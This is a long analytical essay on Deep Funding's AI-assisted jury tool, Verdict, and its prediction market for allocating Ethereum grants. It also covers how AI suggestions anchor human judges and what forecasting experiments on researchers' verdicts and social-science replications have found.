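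He had good reasons for offering so much help. Most jurors had never done anything like this, and few people know all 98 projects in the new round. Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature, and some said they felt more confident with them. The first app's package comparisons had largely failed because maintainers faced long lists of irrelevant items. With Verdict's table, a maintainer might correct four to seven entries instead of scanning 70. These corrections could add information the AI lacked. One maintainer argued for giving a package much more weight because of its role in upcoming work on Ethereum.

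Finding people to do the judging was harder than building the tool, Verdict. Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation publicised the launch, but after about three months Verdict had around 50 logins and only about 20 people had completed the process. Most of the data came from people the organisers already knew and had messaged personally. The best data came when Mehta sat down with maintainers, in person or on calls, but this can't be done for thousands of packages.

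While Niemerg was still building the maintainers' part of Verdict, the organisers counted about 500 judgments, including 200 comparisons between core projects. That was about two comparisons for each independent weight in a set of 98, compared with about 14 in the trial. Unless the number of comparisons grew much larger, a few extreme answers could distort the results even more in the new round. Evaluators receive only recognition for their work.

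Niemerg proposes that every project supply at least one juror before it can receive money. This could bring in nearly a hundred well-informed people, each with a financial interest in the result. The conflict of interest is most direct for originality scores, which determine how much of its funding a project keeps. Organisers who adopt the rule should at least stop jurors from scoring their own projects, although Niemerg sees maintainers' knowledge of their own projects as an advantage.

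### A recommendation with a known source

Niemerg based Verdict's recommendations on weights that Gasquez had published, so they are not an independent second opinion. Those weights came from comparisons by language models. For each pair, Niemerg worked out which project the weights favoured and by how much, put that answer into the recommending model's instructions, and told the model to disagree with it less than 10% of the time. He did this because, when he had earlier asked a model to imitate the ten busiest jurors, it tended to favour whichever project came first and often gave a multiplier of 5 regardless of the weights.

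The summaries also depend on Gasquez's ranking. Niemerg used a model to write them, and gave it each project's rank and examples of how the language should change with a project's importance. A juror who ignored the recommendation would still read a description written to suit the project's rank.

The organisers then use the jurors' answers to score competitors, including Gasquez and others who rely on language models. A competitor whose weights resemble his can earn credit for agreeing with jurors who were following his weights. Suppose jurors working alone would agree with the recommendation 60% of the time, but half of them accept it automatically when they see it. Measured agreement would be 80%. Jurors would also agree more with one another, so the jury would look more reliable while supplying less independent information. *JABER* (2026), a study of quality control in labelling, warns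 against treating agreement that comes from a shared bias as strong evidence that an answer is correct.

In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the competitor i-anasop reasoned that most jurors would edit only a few of the pre-filled package weights, and so based an entry mainly on those weights. Adjusting them with other public data reduced the error on three projects by only about 12%, from 1.037 to 0.910. Another entrant trained a model to predict how the jury would correct each pre-filled weight. About 60% of that model's predictive gain came from the package's rank in the pre-filled list.

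The maintainers made real changes to the pre-filled weights. If i-anasop's starting error of 1.037 is the total for the three projects, they moved about 17% of an average project's package money away from those weights. But nobody knows how much further their answers would have been from the weights if they had started with a blank table.

### What suggestions do to human judgment

Experiments on other tasks suggest that the effect could be large. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled the themes in quotations from community discussions. Each quotation went to five people, and a label counted if at least three chose it. These majority labels included 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when people worked without seeing them, and 81% to 87% when people saw them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The share of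 suggestions that all five people accepted rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted, just as Verdict's weights are already filled in.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human labels, much as competitors are graded against the jury's judgments. Its score on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. The suggestions didn't save people any time.

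That experiment used crowdworkers, and Ethereum's experts may be harder to sway, but *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) found that AI-written reasons influenced subjective judgments of new inventions at every level of expertise. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is a later account of the same experiment, in which 228 evaluators saw no AI recommendation, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with an explanation. Explanations made people rely on the AI more. This is a problem for Verdict, because a committee of three accepts only judgments with strong written reasons, and a juror can easily take reasons from the explanation on the screen.

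It can be hard to tell whether a suggestion is good enough to follow, as *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows. In the study, 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an imperfect AI. The AI's help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when judged by labels from the same public collection that supplied the AI's training data. A separate panel of radiologists considered only 27 of the images clear enough to classify. On those, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

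The students answered before they saw the AI's answer, so the experiment also recorded when they changed their minds. They switched on about 12% of the images the panel found indeterminate and 7% of the clear ones. If jurors are also swayed more when the answer is unclear, Verdict's recommendation will matter most for close comparisons between core projects, where an independent answer would be most useful. The radiologists on the panel often disagreed with one another too, so their answers can't be treated as ground truth.

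The effort needed to correct an error also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Verdict's table has a similar imbalance, since leaving a weight alone takes no work and changing it takes some thought. In the experiment, bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, so paying jurors might help with recruitment without making them more independent. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

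Language models have a similar weakness, so Verdict's recommending model is a poor check on the weights behind it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a model judge corrected about 22% of wrong labels when it did not see them, but only 11% when its instructions included the earlier label and related information. Niemerg's model was given the earlier answer in its instructions and was also told to follow it nine times out of ten.

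### Collecting the juror's answer first

The simplest remedy is to hide the recommendation until the juror has answered, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled characteristics of speakers from text, did with its annotators. Removing AI help altogether would be a mistake, because people in that project who worked through large batches often missed about half of the correct labels. A maintainer facing 70 packages could easily overlook some too. Verdict could ask maintainers to name their most important packages and give them rough weights, then show them the AI's table and let them revise.

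Another possibility is to hide the AI's suggestions from a random group and compare the results. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) did this with people labelling objects in images. A small set of labels made without suggestions revealed a clear bias in some image collections and little or none in one collection of driving scenes. Because the bias varies, it has to be measured in Verdict. If the organisers had hidden the recommendation for half of the 200 comparisons between core projects, they could have estimated the effect of showing it on agreement to within about 12 percentage points.

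Recording each juror's answer both before and after each recommendation would be more precise, because it compares jurors with themselves. It would add a few seconds per pair and require no new jurors. The organisers could score competitors on the first answers and use the second ones to see what jurors had overlooked. For this to work, the summaries would have to leave out the projects' ranks, since jurors read the summaries before giving either answer.

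## Deep Funding's prediction market in verdicts not yet given

Deep Funding also runs a prediction market in which people and programs bet on what a jury would decide, and the jurors' answers settle the bets. In the $350,000 round that followed the trial, the market's prices determine how much each project receives.

Yeung and colleagues moved from a contest to a market for several reasons. Traders can bet on only the projects they know, whereas contest entrants had to submit a weight for every project. Organisers can repeat rounds without new prize money, because winnings come from other traders and from money the organisers leave in the market. Confident traders can stake more and so move the weights further, although this gives influence to wealthy traders as well as knowledgeable ones. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg adds that a market needs fewer jury answers, since traders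 also set prices for items the jury never examines.

### Tokens that pay only if the jury looks

Three linked markets set the payments. In the market for core projects, a trader pays $1 for a full set of 98 tokens, one per project. When the market settles, each token pays 1 cent for each percentage point of weight the jury gives its project. The weights add up to 100%, so a full set always pays $1. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update by the round's operators, the leaders were Foundry, a toolkit for developers, at 3.3% and go-ethereum, a program that runs the network, at 3.1%. If the jury gave go-ethereum 5%, someone who had bought its token for 3.1 cents would make 1.9 cents.

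This market is designed for a jury that weighs every core project, while the originality market allows for a jury that evaluates only some of them. In the originality market, $1 buys a set of evaluation tokens, one for each project. If the jury evaluates ten projects, the tokens for those ten pay 10 cents each and the rest pay nothing, so a full set again pays $1. A trader can split an evaluation token into an UP token and a DOWN token, which share its payout. If the jury puts the project's originality at 80%, UP gets 80% of the payout and DOWN gets 20%.

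Suppose there are 100 projects and the jury will judge ten. A trader puts in $100 and receives 100 evaluation tokens for each project. She thinks one project is much more original than its price of 50% implies, so she exchanges her 100 evaluation tokens in it for 200 UP tokens. If the jury judges the project and rates it 80%, her UP tokens pay $16, whereas the evaluation tokens would have paid $10. If the jury doesn't judge it, she loses nothing, because her tokens in the ten judged projects still pay $100. The project has a one-in-ten chance of being judged, so her expected gain is only 60 cents, but she can use the same $100 to make a similar bet on each of the other 99 projects.

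The market for dependencies combines the two designs. Tokens for a project's packages pay out only if the jury weighs that project's dependencies, and then in proportion to each package's weight.

The operators illustrate the payments with a hypothetical weight of 10% for go-ethereum, which would bring it $35,000 of the $350,000. With an originality price of 80%, go-ethereum keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. A package with a fifth of the dependency weight gets $1,400. At go-ethereum's actual weight price of 3.1%, the project and its dependencies would share $10,850.

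### Why a price might improve on a verdict

Yeung and colleagues argue that prices can both reduce the noise in jurors' answers and extend the verdicts to unjudged items. They treat a verdict as the sum of three parts:

verdict = true value + shared bias + noise

The market's price can be closer to the jury's average than the verdict that settles it. Suppose half the jurors would put a project's originality at 70% and half at 90%, and one juror picked at random will settle the market. The verdict will miss the jury's average of 80% by 10 points whichever juror is picked, but a trader who can't tell which juror it will be should value the project at 80%.

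Shared bias is harder to remove, and keeping the jurors' identities secret seems unlikely to be enough. The designers suggest that if organisers do this, traders won't know the jurors' bias and will trade on the true value instead. But traders can learn what such jurors tend to like from the hundreds of earlier comparisons that the organisers have published with the jurors' reasons. If jurors habitually exaggerate, a trader who corrects for the exaggeration will lose money to one who predicts it.

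The conditional tokens extend verdicts to unjudged projects. An UP token pays only if the jury judges the project, and so does the evaluation token that a trader gives up for it. The chance of evaluation therefore cancels out when traders compare the two, and the price should settle at

price = E(verdict | the jury judges this project)

which is the average verdict that traders expect if the jury judges the project. When organisers choose projects at random, this is the same as the verdict traders would expect for the project in general, and the price can stand in for a verdict that nobody gives.

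### How the jury's cases are chosen

The argument holds only if projects are selected at random and traders don't know in advance which ones the jury will judge. Yeung and colleagues state both conditions, and compare traders to students who must study every topic because any could come up in the exam. Yet in the same paper they plan to have the jury judge markets with volatile prices and markets that someone pays to have evaluated.

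Paid evaluation can distort prices because the person who pays may know something. Suppose a project's originality verdict would be either 50% or 90%, with equal probability, so that the average is 70%. The maintainers of its dependencies can tell which, and gain if the jury lowers the score. If the verdict would be 50%, somebody pays for an evaluation 40% of the time, and if it would be 90%, only 10% of the time. The expected verdict among evaluated cases is then

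(0.4 × 50% + 0.1 × 90%) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 58%

and traders should price the project at 58%. If it has $35,000 to divide, it would keep $20,300 instead of the $24,500 that the average verdict implies, even if no jury ever examined it. The error would run the other way if projects paid for evaluations more readily than their dependencies did.

Volatility is less of a problem for the expected verdict, because every trader can see it and allow for it. It mainly weakens the incentive to correct prices that haven't moved. The jury is unlikely to look at a price that has been wrong for weeks without any trading, so a trader gains almost nothing by correcting it. A manipulator could also raise a price slowly enough to avoid attention.

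Kleros, an arbitration company that Lesaege co-founded, had a related problem in a market on film ratings. As Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* explains, traders predicted how Lesaege would rate 16 films, of which he would watch only five: the three with the highest prices, one at random and one of his choice. Traders who thought a top-three film was overpriced had a reason not to sell too much of it, because if it dropped out of the top three, Lesaege would probably not watch it and their bet would make no profit. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* describes the general idea as judging a small random sample, but only one of these five films was chosen at random.

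Deep Funding's originality sample came closer to meeting the designers' condition than their plan did, because Verdict assigns each juror three randomly chosen projects to score. *Field Notebook* and a write-up beside it show that the organisers published jury scores for the originality of 16 of the 98 projects during the contest. They also published dependency weights for checkpointz, Prysm and Hardhat, the only three of 83 projects with public jury data when i-anasop wrote in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. Anyone still trading on dependencies then knew three of the projects the jury had judged, and had less reason to study the other 80.

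The market for core projects has a different gap. It needs a jury weight for each of the 98 projects, but the 171 comparisons that the organisers released in June 2026 covered only 59 of them, according to a competitor called Ash in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. Comparisons that the organisers held back may cover the rest. If they don't, the formula can't calculate weights for the missing projects, and the organisers will need another way to settle those bets.

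### The committee that filters the evidence

A committee decides which of the jurors' answers count, so even a random sample of answers would not stay random. Andrew Coathup, Conor Svenson and Mehta read the individual comparisons and keep those with strong written reasons, and only those settle the market. The three can add members by a two-to-one vote. The operators call the arrangement a stopgap and acknowledge that the committee has significant power.

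Some filter makes sense when anyone with an Ethereum name can act as a juror. But traders now have to predict which arguments the committee will accept, as well as the jurors' opinions. Suppose 50 jurors prefer A to B and 50 prefer B to A. If the committee accepts 80% of the answers that favour A and 60% of those that favour B, the accepted answers favour A by 40 to 30, even though the jurors were evenly split.

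The committee can also see the market's prices while it chooses. Coathup and Svenson come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose projects were in the trial and went straight into the new round. The operators, who include Mehta, added their own Deep Funding repository to the round by hand. The people with these connections decide which evidence sets the traders' profits, though there is no sign that anyone has favoured a project. The operators plan to track the share of answers that the committee accepts. It would be more informative to publish the rejected answers too, along with the weights that the full set of answers would have produced.

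### Trading against the pool

A market in 98 obscure quantities can't rely on buyers and sellers turning up at the same moment. The organisers therefore put money into pools that will always trade, at a price that rises with each purchase. Take a simple pool that holds $500 in cash and $500 worth of one project's tokens. Spending d dollars on the tokens multiplies their price by

(1 + d/500)²

Suppose a trader thinks a project with a starting weight of 1% deserves 2%, and spends $200, about the subsidy that one competitor reports early in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. The purchase raises the price to 1.96%. If the pool held $5,000 on each side instead, the same purchase would raise it only to 1.08%. In a $350,000 round, the project would receive about $6,900 with the small pool and $3,800 with the large one, even though the trader's opinion and budget are the same.

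Seer, the platform hosting the market, uses pools that operate only within a set price range. This changes the numbers, but the result still depends on the pool's size. The operators recognise that prices hardly change when the pool holds too much money and swing wildly when it holds too little. They would like to try a liquidity-sensitive market maker, in which the pool's depth depends on how much people trade.

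The trial used about $44,000 of liquidity and returned about $38,000. The operators treat the $6,000 loss as the price of information, or about $133 for each of the 45 projects. A liquidity pool generally loses money when traders move its prices towards the eventual verdicts, so the loss is modest evidence that they did so on average. It doesn't show that they forecast unseen judgments well, because the organisers settled the market with jury data that contest entrants had largely seen.

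Traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions in the trial. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy, five made a profit and three made minor losses. The operators presented this as good news for a system that pays people for accurate judgment. This is weak evidence, because if each of these eight had an even chance of profiting, five or more would profit 36% of the time. The pool's loss also made it easier for the average trader to gain.

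Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and the market, objects in his notes, *Deep Funding*, that entering early may matter more than having a good model. The first trader to correct a bad starting price collects the profit, and someone with a better model who arrives a week later may find little left to correct. If people with better models stay away, the final prices will be worse.

The choice of formula also affects profits. The designers chose Huber loss to settle the market and squared error to score the contest, so the same jury answers could give a project two different weights. In the trial, the weight of the Ethereum Improvement Proposals repository seemed very sensitive to the formula, and a token in that repository might have paid almost twice as much under Huber loss as under squared error.

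In the new round, Seer lets subsidised traders keep any profit and, if they lose money, asks them to return only what is left of the credit. This attracts people who have no savings to risk, but it also rewards gambling. Suppose a trader bets a $200 credit with a 30% chance of doubling it and a 70% chance of losing it all. The bet loses $80 on average, but the trader gains $60 on average because Seer bears the loss. Seer plans to give credits only to people with a good record, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

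### What it costs to inflate a price

Because prices set the payments, a project may be willing to trade at a loss. Take the project with $35,000 to divide and an originality that the jury would put at 80%. If it pushes its price to 100%, it keeps an extra $7,000 that should have gone to its dependencies. Let q be the chance that the jury evaluates its originality, and L the trading loss if that happens. If the verdict then replaces the price, the attempt pays on average when

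(1 − q) × $7,000 > q × L

The operators had collected 50 originality judgments when they wrote their update. If these were spread at random over 98 projects, they would cover about 39, so q would be about 40%. The loss would then have to exceed $10,500 to deter the project. If the jury evaluated only one project in ten, the loss would have to exceed $63,000. The deterrent is weaker still if the verdict settles the bets but doesn't change the payment, because the project then keeps the $7,000 even if the jury evaluates it.

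The designers reply that manipulation is a profit opportunity for everyone else. If the project drives UP to 99 cents for each dollar that an evaluation token pays, DOWN costs 1 cent and will pay 20 cents when the jury decides on 80%. That twentyfold return should attract traders, who need little money to take advantage of it. This is a good answer in an active market, where a project that wanted to hold the price at 99% would have to keep buying from everyone who disagreed.

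A quiet market offers much less protection. Suppose the project trades against a simple pool that will be worth $10,000 if the jury evaluates the project's originality. The project spends about $560 on UP tokens to raise the price from 80% to 99%, and the verdict will make those tokens worth about $505. It loses about $57, and another trader who pushed the price back would gain about the same amount, far less than the $7,000 the project is competing for. Concentrating the pool's money near the current price could increase both the project's loss and the trader's gain up to about twentyfold, but they would still be far below $10,500.

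The round's market looked quiet. At the time of the update, trades totalled about $1,500, less than a quarter of what the project in the example could gain from a single false price. Gasquez also warns that projects may distort prices at the last minute, when nobody has time to respond. The organisers could make this harder by paying according to the average price over several weeks, or by closing the market at a random moment.

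Anyone who loses money to a false price may also pay for an evaluation. This works best when one person has a lot at stake. If 70 packages share the $7,000 loss, the average package loses only $100, and its maintainer has little reason to pay for a jury that benefits everyone.

As a further safeguard, Gitcoin's page for the round says that the operators' judgment or an evaluator's may replace the market's weights if the operators suspect manipulation or prices are highly volatile. This would probably stop the manipulation in Gitcoin's example, in which models assign zero to every project but one. If a project moved from 80% to 95%, manipulation would be harder to distinguish from its supporters' sincere belief that it is original. The operators would then have to decide case by case, and people would have to trust them much as they trust an ordinary grants committee.

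Future rounds may give projects another reason to inflate prices. The operators are considering a limit of 128 projects, with a growing bond for anyone adding a new one. The person who posted the bond could lose it if the market valued the project too low. Buying the project's tokens would then protect the bond as well as raise the payment.

### The $350,000 round

For the new round, the organisers took the starting prices of all 98 projects from the trial's winning model. The $1,500 in trades was about 15% of what traders had staked in the trial, although the new round had more than twice as many core projects and two more markets. If traders had spread the $1,500 evenly over the core projects, and each project had a simple pool with $500 on each side, their purchases would have moved each price by about 6%. On those assumptions, the starting prices would have determined how most of the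 money was divided.

For dependencies, the market's starting prices came from the same AI system as the pre-filled weights in Verdict's table. If traders don't move the prices and maintainers keep most of the weights, prices and verdicts will agree closely, but neither will be an independent check on the other.

The operators planned to settle the market after Gitcoin's next funding round, GG25, but they don't appear to have published a settlement. The accompanying contest for core projects closed on 19 June 2026, and one entrant who wrote afterwards was still waiting for the final ranking. It is therefore too early to compare the market's final prices with the jury's final verdicts.

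One contest entry allows a partial comparison between the market and the jury. Ash submitted the market's prices unchanged and received an error score of 0.3879, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the submitted weights and the jury's. When both sets of weights add up to 1, half of that sum is the share of money that would have to move to match the jury's weights. By the jury's standard, the market had therefore misallocated about 19% of the money among the projects scored at that stage.

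Some competitors did considerably better. Before the organisers released the jury's weights, Ash's own models reached 0.2504 and those of another competitor, Achankun, reached 0.2555. But both had repeatedly revised their models in response to leaderboard scores. The market prices weren't adjusted this way, so these figures exaggerate the models' advantage. Achankun's first entry, built from the trial's data, scored 0.4297, somewhat worse than the market. But that entry wasn't the list of starting weights, and without a score for that list, we can't tell whether trading improved the weights.

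Even if prices closely match the jury's weights at settlement, traders may not have predicted those weights. On 3 June 2026 the organisers published jury weights for 50 of the 98 projects, and Achankun got almost zero error in the contest by copying them. Traders could have copied them too if the market was still open. A fair test would use only the projects whose verdicts stayed hidden and check whether the last prices before 3 June were closer to the jury's weights than the starting prices were. If they weren't, the organisers could have paid out according to the starting weights and saved the cost of the market.

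## Forecasting a researcher's verdicts and the results of replications

Deep Funding's market has no published settlement to compare with its prices, but two other projects have compared forecasts with verdicts. In one, people predicted what a single researcher would conclude about claims in a history book. In the other, people and algorithms predicted whether published social science findings would hold up when tested on new data.

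The first grew out of *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018), which suggested that people, and later AIs, could predict the results of intensive evaluations of projects, research papers or risk estimates. The predictions could extend these evaluations to many more cases.

### Predicting one researcher

Jacob Lagerros, Ozzie Gooen and Elizabeth Van Nostrand tried this in 2019 and described it in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that British law favoured industry more than continental law did before the industrial revolution. She first spent three minutes estimating the accuracy of each claim. Nineteen forecasters, most of them already interested in forecasting, then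 predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of research. They earned more the further they beat the group's average. She chose eight of the ten claims at random to research, and the forecasters didn't know in advance which ones.

The organisers gave the researcher the forecasters' sources and arguments but withheld their numbers and opinions until she had reached her own answer, much as Verdict's jurors could answer before seeing a recommendation. She changed none of her verdicts after seeing them. She later spent three more hours on each of two claims and re-rated the others from her notes after a week. Her answers barely changed, so the forecasters were predicting stable judgments.

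Their average forecast scored −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, which is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving it a 5% chance. A second group, of paid crowdworkers, also scored about −4, but they had less time and didn't know whose verdicts they were predicting.

The gap between −0.5 and −4 probably overstates how much the forecasters knew. Logarithmic scores penalise overconfidence heavily, and the organisers suspect that much of the gain came from making the estimates less certain. Her first estimates, with their uncertainty artificially widened, would have been a fairer baseline.

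The forecasts were also expensive, costing an estimated 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand, even excluding the organisers' time. According to *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, each dollar spent on forecasters bought about 73% as much information as a dollar spent on her, which implies that they supplied about 87% as much information in total. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. If two forecasters were enough, and each cost the same, forecasting would cost about 13% as much as asking her. But the first person to answer was usually one of the best, and later forecasters could see the running average, so two forecasters picked at random might do much worse.

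The organisers called the experiment exploratory, and eight claims judged by one person are too few to support firm conclusions. They worried that the comments she read had pulled her verdicts towards the forecasts, even though she didn't see the numerical forecasts. Two earlier pilots, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, had predicted her verdicts poorly. The organisers also worried that the questions easiest to delegate to forecasters might be the least important. They gave the example of an investor who backs one start-up in a hundred. Forecasters who always predicted a refusal would be right 99% of the time but would miss the start-up the investor backs, which is the only case that matters.

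One reader asked why the organisers didn't hire people to research the claims and pay them according to the quality of their work, since judging research is usually easier than doing it. An employer can reward a researcher for pointing out that the evaluator is biased, whereas a forecaster who notices the bias makes money only by predicting the biased verdicts, as in Deep Funding's market. The organisers partly address this by asking forecasters for their own opinions as well as their predictions, because someone who predicts the evaluator accurately and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't.

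### When one claim in twenty pays

The second project was far larger. In 2019 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, started SCORE, a programme to rate the credibility of thousands of social science claims. One of its teams, Replication Markets, planned to have people forecast about 300 claims a month. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, put the total at about 3,000 claims, of which researchers would test about 5%.

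Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if a claim replicates, and a trader thinks the chance is 70%. If the organisers resolve a fraction q of the claims and refund the stakes on the rest, her expected profit per contract is

q × (0.70 − 0.50) + (1 − q) × 0

She expects to make 20 cents per contract if every claim is resolved, and 1 cent if q = 5%. Her best bet is the same in both cases, because multiplying all her possible profits by 5% doesn't change which is largest. But she has much less reason to read the paper before betting if q = 5%. If reading it takes $15 worth of her time, and the price stays at 50 cents as she buys, she must buy 75 contracts for $37.50 to cover her time when every claim is resolved, and 1,500 contracts for $750 when q = 5%.

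The organisers can restore her incentive by making each payment 20 times larger. They should then expect to pay as much in prizes as if they had resolved every claim at the original rate, so they save only on evaluations. Payment also depends more on luck, because a forecaster who carefully researches 20 claims has a 36% chance that nobody tests any of them.

Whether the scheme saves money depends on how much an evaluation costs compared with a forecast. If forecasting costs r per claim, evaluation costs E, and a fraction q of the claims are evaluated, the average cost per claim is r + qE. In Van Nostrand's experiment r was 1.2 times E, so forecasting every claim and having her check only one in twenty would have cost 25% more than asking her about all of them. A replication can take a team months. If one costs $20,000 and the forecasts for each claim cost $200, testing 5% of claims brings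 the average to $1,200, or 6% of the cost of replicating everything.

### Paying people to agree

Replication Markets also ran surveys, and it paid participants in the opening survey without waiting for replications. It scored each person's forecasts against those of the other participants, which it used as a noisy substitute for the outcome, and corrected for the estimated noise. Such payments are attractive when trusted answers are scarce, but they can reward people for agreeing on something easier to observe than the truth.

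*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses this problem using students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay properly or just check its length. If the whole class grades by length, everyone agrees and gets the full reward for almost no work. Gao and colleagues prove that no general-purpose scheme based only on the students' reports can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward, because such a scheme can't distinguish agreement about length from agreement about quality.

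Their alternative is to have a teaching assistant grade a random share p of the essays. A student whose essay comes up is paid for matching the assistant, and otherwise gets a flat reward. Careful reading is then worthwhile if

p × (expected reward from reading − expected reward from glancing) > cost of reading

Suppose a match earns 10 points, readers match the assistant 80% of the time if they read carefully and 50% of the time if they glance, and careful reading takes effort worth 0.6 points. Careful reading then raises the expected reward for a checked essay by 3 points, so the assistant must check more than 20% of the essays to make careful reading worth the effort.

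Now suppose that on unchecked essays the organisers replace the flat reward with 10 points for matching another student. If the rest of the class grades by length, a student who glances always matches them, while one who reads matches them half the time and loses 5 points on average. Reading pays for that student only if

3p − 5(1 − p) > 0.6

which requires checking more than 70% of the essays. If the whole class could switch to careful reading together, and careful readers matched one another 80% of the time, the switch would make them better off only with more than 52% checked. Adding rewards for agreement has increased the number of trusted grades needed. Under fairly natural assumptions, Gao and colleagues show that none of the general-purpose peer schemes they knew of needs fewer checks than the flat reward.

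The flat reward works better because a student's best choice no longer depends on what classmates do. By the same formula, a larger reward can make up for fewer checks. At p = 5%, a match with the assistant would have to earn 40 points instead of 10.

The result assumes that rewards cost the organiser nothing, which is reasonable for marks but not for prize money. It also guards against a class settling on the lazy arrangement, and the evidence on how often people do this is mixed. In some experiments people reported honestly under peer schemes, and in another they colluded. Peer comparison can also work when trusted answers anchor it. In one design that Gao and colleagues discuss, staff check a top tier of students, and each lower tier is scored against students above it. For forecasters, the easy shared signal could be a language model that they all consult.

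### What people's forecasts were worth

At the start of SCORE, 226 people predicted on average that 49% of claims would replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49.3% of 164 papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant result in the original direction. The prediction took little skill, since about half of the findings tested in earlier replication projects had also replicated. Counted by claim, 55% of 274 replicated, so always predicting success would have been right 55% of the time.

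Predicting which claims would replicate was harder. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares Replication Markets with repliCATS, a project in which small groups discussed each claim before giving their forecasts. On 37 high-powered replications, the median accuracy across ways of combining the forecasts was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. Both had an AUC of 0.76, meaning that a claim that replicated had a 76% chance of receiving a higher score than one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

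With 37 claims, the difference in accuracy between the two methods is about two claims. An accuracy of 73% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 85%, and 68% with a true rate from 51% to 80%. The markets therefore look better than always predicting success, and the evidence for the discussion groups' accuracy is weaker. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, but these come from the best-scoring version of each method, and choosing versions by their scores inflates the figures. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a larger set of 132 replications.

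The tested claims were not a random sample of the 3,000. The organisers drew 1,500 eligible papers at random, but researchers then started replications of only 198, depending on what was feasible and who was available. Psychology made up a quarter of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed replications. Nobody knows whether the forecasts are as good for studies that are hard to repeat. A shrewd trader would also have concentrated on claims from studies that looked easy to repeat, because bets on those were the most likely to pay out.

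A replication is also an imperfect verdict. The success rate for SCORE's papers ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success, though the forecasters knew which definition applied to them. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether the finding replicated. In a separate test on 28 replications, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a range of 0.07 to 0.69. They concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting it.

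### Machines that copied the forecasters

SCORE also funded three AI systems meant to produce the ratings cheaply. Their developers designed them to predict the experts' assessments because there were thousands of assessments but few replications. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that the systems matched the spread of human judgments modestly well but couldn't tell which claims had replicated.

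This can happen even if the experts' judgments are informative. Suppose people's forecasts have a correlation of 0.43 with outcomes, as in the 28-study market, and a machine's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with people's forecasts. If the machine's scores contain no other information about outcomes, their correlation with outcomes will be only about 0.17. In a test on 100 replications, chance alone can easily produce a correlation that large. In a related experiment, a market made up only of bots predicted that all 30 test claims would replicate, according to a review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints. Its accuracy was therefore equal to the share of those claims that did replicate.

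Systems trained on replication results have done better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a contest for automated forecasts, scored by the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (the Brier score). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The Center reports that none of the 10 teams in the first round beat 0.25 on its 132 claims. It then released those outcomes for training, and all 15 teams in the second round beat 0.25 with their best model. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, and that the top models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

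In the third round, in 2026, only 8 of 15 teams beat the baseline. The claims came from a project on health behaviour, and 46% replicated, compared with 55% in the second round. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had anchored on the earlier rate. Forecasts that are 10 points too high on average add only 0.01 to the score, but most teams' margins over the baseline were small. Luck may have mattered as much, since the round had just 41 usable claims. A team that always answers 30% or 70% and is right 63% of the time has an expected score of 0.238, but on 41 claims it would fail to beat the baseline about a third of the time.

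The forecasts could still help someone decide which papers to check first. In the third round, 61% of the claims rated most likely to replicate did so, against 29% of those rated least likely. The organisers want Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before they would rely on automated forecasts. A team that answers only 30% or 70% would have to be right about 73% of the time to reach that, roughly the accuracy Replication Markets achieved with human forecasters.

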